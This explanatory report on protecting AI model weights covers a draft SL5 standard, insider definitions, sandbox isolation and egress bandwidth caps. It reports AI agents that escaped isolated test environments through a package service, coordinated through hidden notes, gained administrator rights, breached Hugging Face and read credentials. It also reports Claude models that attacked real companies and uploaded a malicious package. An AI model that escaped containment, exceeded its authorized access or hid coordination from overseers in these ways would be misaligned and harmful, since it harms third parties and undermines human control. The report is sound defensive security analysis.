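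The researcher would write her code in the wider network, where she could try it on a less sensitive model. The code would then go through testing, and the developer would sign it cryptographically. Machines in the enclave would refuse any program not on the approved list, and the AI chips would check the signature before running anything. An intruder who got into the enclave through a valid account could not run his own tools there. He would need to get malicious code past the reviewers or steal the signing key.

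The draft also bans interactive coding sessions in the enclave. In such a session, a programmer types commands and sees the results at once, so she could run code that nobody had tested. The ban would slow her work, because she would have to correct any mistake in her experiment outside the enclave and submit the code again. With a one-day review, ten corrections would take two working weeks. Her results would leave the enclave over a link with a hard cap on outgoing data.

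Under the draft, two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them, a requirement it calls dual authorization. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone who has passed the highest level of staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a developer could enforce dual authorization cryptographically by splitting the secret between two people so that neither can act alone. An administrator who bypassed the approval software would then still lack part of the secret.

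A similar rule covers the secure areas. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Custodians may enter unescorted, but everyone else, including equipment vendors and staff at the second-highest vetting level, needs a custodian as an escort. At each entrance, a pair of interlocking doors prevents anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. These measures make it harder for a technician to tamper with a server unobserved, which no login system can prevent, but they do not stop two custodians working together.

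The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews employees and their references. It repeats screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. From SenL-3 up, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Monitoring becomes more intensive at each level.

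### What the enclave still lacks

The enclave depends on chips that may not be available in time. An AI chip, or accelerator, works alongside a host processor, which runs the operating system and supplies the accelerator with data. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory so that it can shut out a compromised host. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, however, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research architecture from 2024, avoids relying on the host but is not presented as a finished product.

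Even if an accelerator runs only signed code, a compromised host could arrange small, approved operations that are harmless individually into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues find no mechanism in current commercial accelerators that prevents this. One proposed remedy is for the accelerator's built-in software to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to combine operations into larger units and check that no sequence of these units can leak the weights. The researchers say it is an open question whether such methods are practical for normal work, including training and interpretability.

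The draft also notes that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks vendors design their products to withstand, exclude physical attacks. It calls for chips with tamper protection that could, for example, erase sensitive data when someone interferes with them. Manufacturers have to design such features into the chip, which takes years, and the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Until such chips exist, protection against physical attack depends heavily on locks, guards and the two-person rule.

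Those measures depend on trustworthy staff, and Thiergart and colleagues, who want the standard to succeed, doubt that a private company can vet people well enough. A company's version of the SF-86 can draw only on sources lawfully open to private employers, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years preparing a recruit. They suggest that governments may need to help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. They also question the value of letting companies certify their own facilities, as the draft standard allows.

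The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures specific to that case. Many of the same controls should help, since code that a model writes for the enclave would be subject to the same tests and signature requirements as the researcher's code.

### Whether data center staff count as insiders

Developers often run their models in other companies' data centers, so people they do not employ can reach the machines. In 2025 this led to a public dispute about AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The security part of ASL-3 was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, but not "sophisticated" insiders.

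Anthropic defined an insider's sophistication by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access.

A critic argued on an online forum that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment to protect its model weights against corporate espionage. Amazon and Google were running Claude in their data centers, and Microsoft had just agreed to do so. The critic said an executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The commitment excluded insiders, which he took to mean people who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that including data center staff would expand this group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000.

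An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in its partners' clouds as it did everywhere else, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee argued that the critic's scenario was outside the policy's scope, because insiders normally include anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. After further questions, he explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves. The two sides then classified people as follows:

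| Person | The critic | The Anthropic employee |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher who can request access to the weights | Sophisticated insider, excluded | Sophisticated insider, excluded |
| Partner's employee with authorized access to the weights | Outsider, covered | Sophisticated insider, excluded |
| Partner's employee who can reach the machines but has no authorized access to the weights | Outsider, covered | Covered |

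The written policy partly supports the critic. The definitions are in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic separately requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could easily include a data center technician's access. The Anthropic employee said he did not know why the company worded it that way.

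By the end, both sides thought ASL-3 should cover a technician who could reach the machines but was not authorized to access the weights, but they still disagreed about whether it did in practice. The Anthropic employee thought the company was well protected, though he said he did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often managed to break in, and that Anthropic had published a paper on protections that most data centers did not yet have.

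The research on physical attacks makes the critic's technical point more plausible, but it does not show that anyone could take Claude's weights from a particular data center. An espionage team would also have to avoid discovery by colleagues and risk prosecution. The critic estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Without details of the partners' controls, outsiders cannot tell whether an attempt would succeed.

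The exclusion may matter more inside Anthropic than at its partners. If the researcher with the medical experiment worked at Anthropic, she could request temporary access to the weights, which would make her a sophisticated insider. Two-party authorization would make theft harder for her, but Anthropic did not commit to stopping sophisticated insiders under ASL-3. Another participant in the dispute noted that hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account. A criminal group that took over her account would gain the same access. Because Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment covered criminal groups, it would need controls that work even when a thief is using an authorized account.

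## Controls on how systems are configured and isolated

Configuration controls limit even a thief using an authorized account, because they remove paths out of the system instead of checking who may use them.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI models under test had reached other organizations' systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Neither company reported stolen weights, but their accounts provide unusually detailed evidence of how configuration controls fail.

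### How each control removes a path

A network closed by default allows traffic only to destinations the developer has approved. If a training cluster needs three internal services, the developer lists those three, and a thief inside the cluster cannot send the weights directly to a file-sharing site. In an open network, machines can contact any address that isn't blocked, so the developer has to think of every dangerous destination in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists blocking all outbound traffic by default among the results of a company-wide security effort that began in April.

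Developers run each workload, such as a training run or a test, in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox, because a closed network does not stop a program from attacking the machine it runs on. Containers, a common type of sandbox, share the core of the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape onto the host. A virtual machine has its own operating system and runs on simulated hardware. A program that takes over the virtual machine still has to break the simulation software to reach the host, which is usually harder than escaping a container.

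A software allowlist, such as the one in the draft SL5 standard's weight enclave, can also restrict these environments to approved programs. An intruder can still misuse an approved program, especially one that accepts add-ons or runs scripts. Allowlists are also awkward in research, where people and AI models constantly write new code.

An intruder with administrator rights could try to reopen a network path that the developer has closed. Many companies guard against this by keeping network settings in files, as they do with program code, and reviewing each change before applying it. Anthropic runs an automated review of such changes before they take effect. The review works only if nobody can bypass it by changing the live settings directly. It can also miss several changes that each look harmless but together open a path.

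Permanent permissions, or standing privileges, are a risk for programs as well as for staff. If a backup program has permission to read every disk, an attacker who takes it over can read them too. During the attack on Hugging Face, one AI agent used stolen credentials to read details of a single server, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and secrets because the credentials did not cover them. Other agents found credentials with broader permissions elsewhere.

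Shared services are harder to deal with because they are useful. A service that supplies software to many workloads has to be reachable from all of them, and if it also connects to the internet, it joins every workload to the internet. Suppose a sandbox can reach five such services, and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one way out is:

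1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Retiring four of the five services cuts the chance that an attacker breaches at least one to 2%. For a much stronger attacker, with a 50% chance of breaching each service, it cuts that chance from 97% to 50%. Running fewer services still helps against the stronger attacker, but the remaining service is a serious weakness.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents, using software tools to take many steps on their own, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) at first described the setting as a "highly isolated environment" in which the only network access was for installing software packages.

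The packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but Artifactory did, so that it could fetch packages from public sites. Many research workloads shared the same credential for Artifactory. OpenAI had accepted this arrangement because some research needed packages, and fetching them through one internal service seemed safer than letting every sandbox contact public sites. The isolation therefore depended on Artifactory having no flaw that an agent could exploit.

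Agents exploited several vulnerabilities in Artifactory to make it send internet requests on their behalf. They also used it to leave notes for one another, so that one agent's discovery could help others. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that this began well before July.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help in Artifactory | No response reported |
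| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw notes and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff decided it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, then rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through another flaw | Tests had resumed the day before |
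| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led responders to stop the test |

On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory.

The repair on 5 and 6 July closed one flaw but left the rebuilt service connected to the internet. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the requests agents could send to Artifactory. Less than two days after the rebuilt service started, agents were using its internet connection to get out. JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight separate vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*), and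 leaving even one unfixed might still have given agents a way out.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits software that used a language model to sort security alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruders were active there from 9 to 13 July and stopped after the security team cut network access. OpenAI's decisive alert, about activity on its own network, came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access and 54 days after they first obtained it. Responders linked this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company.

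Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this, and concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May.

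The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Neither company reported stolen weights, but OpenAI's technical report does not expressly rule out theft. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets from a service that stored OpenAI's credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not say whether any of these secrets gave access to weights. It later moved the checkpoints of the main model involved to restricted storage, removed other copies, and began changing their encryption keys.

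OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the agents' behavior from 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed signals in May and June, and of the events of 19 July, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

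After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

All six took place in or through an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for Anthropic. Each test asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet access and said so in the prompt. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had an open connection, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

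In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, extracted credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

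The earliest of these runs dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, so the connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was supposed to read them. Such logs are easy to interpret on a closed network, because any outbound connection indicates a mistake.

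Casar also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these were the only incidents. The company later disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August because its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A subsequent two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. METR has begun an independent investigation under an initial eight-week agreement.

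Anthropic reported no theft of weights. It said that no Claude model had copied itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the tests involved ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This separation probably protected the weights more than any control inside the test environment, since it held even though the internet connection was open.

The two companies' failures call for different remedies. OpenAI had a boundary with a permitted opening, and agents found flaws in the service at that opening. Anthropic's intended isolation was missing, and the company thinks the incidents would not have happened had it been in place. Better isolation software would have helped Anthropic little without a check that someone had closed the connection.

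### What the companies changed

OpenAI started by cutting off research sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July, and later removed the service from that environment completely. It required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outbound access from those workloads.

OpenAI then set a more general rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its new network controls must ensure that the compromise of one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Under the July arrangement, a single flaw in Artifactory was enough to give such access. An agent that takes over a service should now meet another barrier that the service cannot change.

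OpenAI applies the rule by placing one layer of network controls around the sandbox and a separate one around the whole cluster. It also tries to prevent workloads from altering their own boundaries. On 19 July, agents created load balancers, which receive internet traffic and pass it to internal machines, and this may have exposed part of the research environment. OpenAI responded with a control that stops anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers there.

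In the earlier example of five services, a second barrier with its own 2% chance of failure would reduce the chance of a way out from 9.6% to about 0.2%. But this assumes the two barriers fail independently. If both rely on the same software, or one stolen administrator account controls both, the second adds little. OpenAI's report therefore calls for independent controls, and it assumes that agents may attack the controls themselves.

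Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model, and the access keys for the model should stay outside the sandbox. Partners should verify this setup before every test and state in the prompt what the model may and may not touch. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved.

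Much of Anthropic's wider hardening predated these incidents. From April, it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights, retired shared internal services, and required the remaining services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Even a developer that secures its own clusters well can leave a path open through systems it does not consider part of them. Anthropic admits that its hardening missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

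### The cost in paused work

Removing an access path also blocks legitimate work that depends on it. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then examined workloads one by one.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet the new controls on 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted its largest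 reinforcement learning run on 28 August, but according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Isolation accounted for only part of these delays, because OpenAI also used the time to expand monitoring and to test whether its models behaved as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company did not consider the new safeguards a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, and that Astra was a separate reason for them. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great but gave no total.

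Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused its own tests for a shorter time. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of the training environments involved were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. The hardening that began in April had already moved about 150 product engineers off other work, and product teams had stopped developing most new features.

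Some of this burden came from making the changes late. A team that builds a new cluster without a shared package service still has to find another way to supply packages, but it doesn't have to stop hundreds of running jobs to remove an existing one. The later burden is smaller but permanent, because someone has to approve a connection for every new tool or data source.

### Checking that the configuration is real

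A configuration protects the weights only while it matches what its owner believes it to be. Even a correct configuration tends to drift, or gradually depart from the intended one. OpenAI's report gives several causes, including mistakes, unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks to create a security gap, and engineers who don't realize that a system matters to security. Drift doesn't require an attack, and the systems usually keep working, so users have no reason to complain.

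The simplest remedy is to compare the live settings with the approved ones. This reveals a firewall rule added by hand but misses errors that were in the approved settings from the start. A more direct check is a connection test, in which a program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address. If it succeeds, the sandbox is not isolated. Such a test would very likely have exposed Anthropic's problem before the first run.

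A check for direct connections would probably not have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox, because the sandbox had none. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but finding the indirect path required a test that attacked the supporting services as the agents later did. OpenAI is now building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. Anthropic asks partners to let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. Because the attempt might succeed, it should happen without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

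Even a good attack test shows only that one attacker failed on one occasion. A stronger model, a longer attempt or a later change to the system could give a different result.

All these checks are detective controls, so somebody still has to close any path they reveal. A developer can automatically block a run until the test passes, but this does nothing about paths that the test cannot find or that open later. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for the settings to change after a check at the start.

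A connection test finds an open path even if no model has used it, so it can catch problems that transcripts don't show. Reviewers can also miss a path that a model did use if they read only a sample of transcripts, as Anthropic generally had for its evaluations. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the 6 harmful runs among 141,006 runs.

People also have to believe what the checks find. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults that ranged from misconfigurations to tasks a model could cheat on. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use. Most of the faults concerned the quality of training, so the figure doesn't measure how many environments had open network paths, but it shows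 how quickly errors accumulate when a company builds environments faster than it can check them.

How often to test depends on how quickly a thief could use an open path. If a path opens at a random time, a monthly check finds it after about 15 days on average, and a daily check after about 12 hours. Copying out a terabyte of weights at 1 gigabit per second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so even a daily check will usually come too late if a thief is already inside when the path opens.

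## Limits on how much data can leave

A developer can stretch the transfer of stolen weights from hours to weeks or months by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. This egress limit works regardless of how the intruder got in, which account they took over, or how well they disguise the traffic. If all outgoing data must cross one link that carries 1 million bits a second, the intruder can't send data out faster than that.

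A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte of weights while still allowing a fair amount of ordinary traffic. It would be little use for protecting email or source code, which may come to only a few megabytes, because a cap tight enough to hold that back would also stop almost all ordinary work.

### Transfer times

The shortest possible transfer time is the size of the file divided by the rate of the link. For a model of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, the times are:

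| Cap on outgoing data | Most that can leave in a day | Shortest time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 108 terabytes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.1 terabytes | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 108 gigabytes | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 11 gigabytes | 93 days |

These times assume that the cap covers every route out. If ten data centers each hold a copy of the model behind their own 1-megabit cap, an intruder who controls all ten could copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about 9 days. The developer therefore has to add up the caps on all the copies.

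The intruder must also be unable to raise the cap. If the 1-megabit limit is only a software setting on a 10-gigabit link, someone who gains the right to change that setting can cut the transfer time from 93 days to 13 minutes.

### Making room for customers' answers

A cap is easy to set on machines that only store weights. Machines that run the model for customers have to send out answers, and the cap can't be lower than the traffic those answers need. Suppose customers receive 100 billion tokens a day from a 1-terabyte model. Sixteen bits are enough to number 65,536 different tokens, so at 16 bits each the answers take up:

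100,000,000,000 × 16 bits = 1.6 trillion bits = 200 gigabytes a day

At that rate, the answers add up to the size of the model in 5 days. A cap high enough to let them all through would also let an intruder take the model in 5 days by replacing every answer with stolen data. If the developer compresses the answers to 2 bits per token, they total only 25 gigabytes a day. The developer can then lower the cap to match, and stealing the model would take at least 40 days.

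An intruder who replaced every answer would cut off every customer and draw complaints within minutes. If he could use only a tenth of the traffic without attracting attention, the theft would take 50 days without compression and 400 days with it. But traffic has peaks, and if the link were built for twice the average load, it could carry the compressed traffic and the intruder could still take the model in 20 days. The developer can prevent this by allowing short bursts but capping each day's total.

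Real traffic may be much heavier than in this example. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimated that OpenAI produced about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model was about the same size, so if a cap were the only defense, an attacker would need about a day to take the weights. He based his estimate on the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but he seems to have made an arithmetic error. He gives the size of a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each as 500 gigabytes, when it is 2 terabytes. With that corrected, his method gives about 4 terabytes a day for OpenAI, and the attacker would need only about 6 hours.

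A commenter on the post used figures from Google and xAI to suggest that a data center produces 1 to 10 terabytes of answers per day and that a model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. Rinberg largely agreed. Given those ranges, the fastest possible theft of uncompressed weights would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days. Both were guessing from public statements, because developers publish neither number.

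Speech and images make the problem worse because they take up more data than text. Ten pages of text a day for one user, at 2 bits per token, come to less than 2 kilobytes. Half an hour of speech at 24,000 bits a second is 5.4 megabytes, about 3,000 times as much. A developer can send only text through the cap and have a separate program outside turn it into sound, but this doesn't work if the model produces the sound itself.

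### Greenblatt's upload-limit proposal

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, February 2024) suggests that all the answers a model ever gives might take up less space than its weights. If so, the developer could cap total outgoing data at less than the size of the model, and even an intruder with complete control of the servers could never get the whole model out over the network.

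Greenblatt thought this possible because of the economics of training. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the best model for its money by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. If it expected to run its best model on far more text than the model was trained on, it would do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore guessed that lifetime use would be at most 10 to 100 times the training text, and perhaps well below that. Much of that use is also reading prompts, which enter the data center and don't have to leave it.

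The argument depends heavily on compression. By the rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose it also writes 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime, and that its weights fill 1 terabyte:

| Bits per token | Total size of the answers | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 terabytes | 40 times as large |
| 2 | 5 terabytes | 5 times as large |
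| 0.1 | 250 gigabytes | A quarter of the size |

Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits plausible but optimistic. He proposed to get there with a second, weaker model that the developer could afford to lose:

1. An outer data center receives the customer's question and passes it to an inner one, which alone holds the strong model.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. A copy of the weak model in the inner data center estimates how likely each successive token was, and a program encodes the answer so that likely tokens take up little space.
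4. The outer data center uses its own copy of the weak model to rebuild exactly the same answer, and sends it to the customer.

This method, called arithmetic coding, uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token to which the weak model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with 90% takes 0.15 bits, and one with 0.1% takes 10 bits. The better the weak model imitates the strong one, the less data has to leave. The developer could also train the strong model to write shorter and more predictable answers.

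Fabien Roger tested the coding step for the proposal on Pythia, a family of small open models. He trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one and got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures. In the test, the larger model always gave its most likely answer to short instructions, so the result is weak evidence about long, varied conversations with a commercial model.

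Some data doesn't need to leave the data center. If the model writes several drafts and picks one, the rejected drafts can stay inside, and so can most of the model's private reasoning. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to the data center, with a separate cap on how much data leaves those machines.

Customers expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, so it has to be sent in small pieces. With very tight compression, the addressing information on each piece can take up more data than the text itself. At 0.1 bits per token, ten tokens for each of 128 customers would take only 128 bits, while the addressing information on an ordinary internet message takes at least 320 bits. Greenblatt suggested batching customers' answers together and writing a new network protocol with very short labels.

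He gave the proposal about a 25% chance of fairly cheaply preventing anyone from taking the weights without defeating the data center's physical security. He gave compression and upload limits about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defense. He said he was not a security expert, and he lacked the traffic figures that only AI companies have.

Greenblatt's main example now looks out of date. He imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that generated 800 trillion tokens in all, enough for a short book for every person on earth. At 0.1 bits per token, that output would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. But the commenter on Rinberg's post estimated that Google's models were generating around 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, which would reach 800 trillion in eight months. For a 5-terabyte model, which is nearer the commenter's range, 800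 trillion tokens would be twice the size of the weights at 0.1 bits per token and 40 times their size at 2 bits. Google's total covers all its models, while Greenblatt's argument is only about a company's best one. Even so, a lifetime cap now looks very hard to combine with a popular public service, though a cap that delays theft remains practical.

### Measured gains from compressing answers

Two years after the proposal, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers could be compressed. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, which already limits its outgoing bandwidth. The last column below uses the paper's starting point, where one day of uncompressed answers contains as much data as the model itself.

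| Method | Tested on | Compressed size | Shortest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding with a language model | Chatbot conversations | 18% | 5.6 days |
| The same, with adapters for different subjects | Chatbot conversations | 9% | 11 days |
| A short rewrite, then arithmetic coding | Math and programming problems | 3–4% | 25–33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Math, science and programming problems | 0.06–0.4% | At least 250 days, if it always worked |

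The adapters, called LoRAs, are small add-ons that tune the predicting model to a subject such as medicine. Choosing the adapter from the customer's question alone kept nearly all of the gain. This result is the safest to build on because arithmetic coding returns exactly the original text. At about four characters per token, plain text takes 32 bits per token, and 9% of that is roughly 3 bits. In the earlier example of 100 billion tokens a day, using 3 bits per token would change the time from 40 days to 27.

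Having the model rewrite its answers more briefly saves more data but changes what the customer receives. A model asked to restate its answers as briefly as it could showed no loss of accuracy on one math test and one programming test. A customer who wants a correct number may not mind, but someone who asked for a detailed explanation or a finished letter probably would.

The yes-or-no method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, attempts a problem and writes ten questions about its own solution, such as whether a certain step is right. Opus, the large model, answers each one yes or no, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the link, because the inner data center can reproduce them by running an identical copy of Haiku. Only the ten one-bit answers leave, compared with about 18,000 bits for a typical Opus answer to a competition math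 problem.

Even with the method, Haiku usually got the harder problems wrong. It solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku originally could not on the easier tests, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On a school math test, Haiku solved 19% of these problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. On competition math, it solved 11% when it answered its own questions and 7% when Opus did, though that test had only 34 such problems.

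Rinberg and colleagues suggest trying the ten questions first and using the other methods when the questions fail, but the failures limit the reduction in size. If the ten questions work for 30% of answers and the other 70% go out at 9% of their original size, the average is about 6%. This extends the shortest theft from 11 days to 16, far short of 250. Rinberg and colleagues accept that the question method is not ready for production.

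### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft's cap

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls as part of its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic says its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. How low the limits must be depends on how quickly the company would notice and react.

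The cap only delays a theft, so this design also relies on detection. The cap makes detection easier, because a thief on a slow link must either take a long time or use a conspicuous share of the traffic. Anthropic says that setting the limits also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its detection.

Outsiders cannot judge how much Anthropic's bandwidth limits would slow a theft, because the company has not published them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The August report still lists the limits among ten main security controls, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so the bandwidth limits may have weaknesses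 that the public version omits.

In addition to monitoring, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave and prevents theft "even if attempts go undetected". The developer would set the limit low enough that moving the weights out takes too long to be worthwhile. The draft doesn't specify a limit because it depends on the model's size and on the attacker.

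Hardware limits are useful because an intruder cannot use software to speed up a slow cable. Greenblatt described a strict version, in which all outgoing data crosses cables too slow to carry the weights in any reasonable time. Splitters on the cables would send copies of the signal to several bit counters from different manufacturers. The counters would have no internet connection, only a screen that staff can read. The developer would also have to limit signals hidden in the timing of messages, which counting bits would miss.

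The SL5 cap can be much tighter than Anthropic's because the draft's network serves the company's own research and has no outside customers. Suppose 1,000 researchers share an enclave with a cap of 100 kilobits a second. Moving 1 terabyte out would take two and a half years. At 16 bits per token, the link could still carry 540 million tokens a day, or 540,000 for each researcher, which is several novels' worth of text.

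AI agents can produce far more text than people read, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could strip out the model's reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send only the plan for an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft requires other controls where they are not. The outputs of a popular public chatbot would probably be too large for such a cap from the start.

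### Compressed weights and slow theft

A thief can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can shrink far more than ordinary practice suggests if the thief is willing to do extra work to restore them. With tenfold compression, the last row of the transfer table becomes:

| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte as stored | The same model compressed tenfold |
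|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so nobody outside the AI companies knows how well this works on frontier models. A cautious developer should still base its cap on outgoing data on the compressed size of the weights. If the developer compresses its answers tenfold and lowers the cap to match, but a thief also compresses the weights tenfold, the theft takes as long as it would have without any compression.

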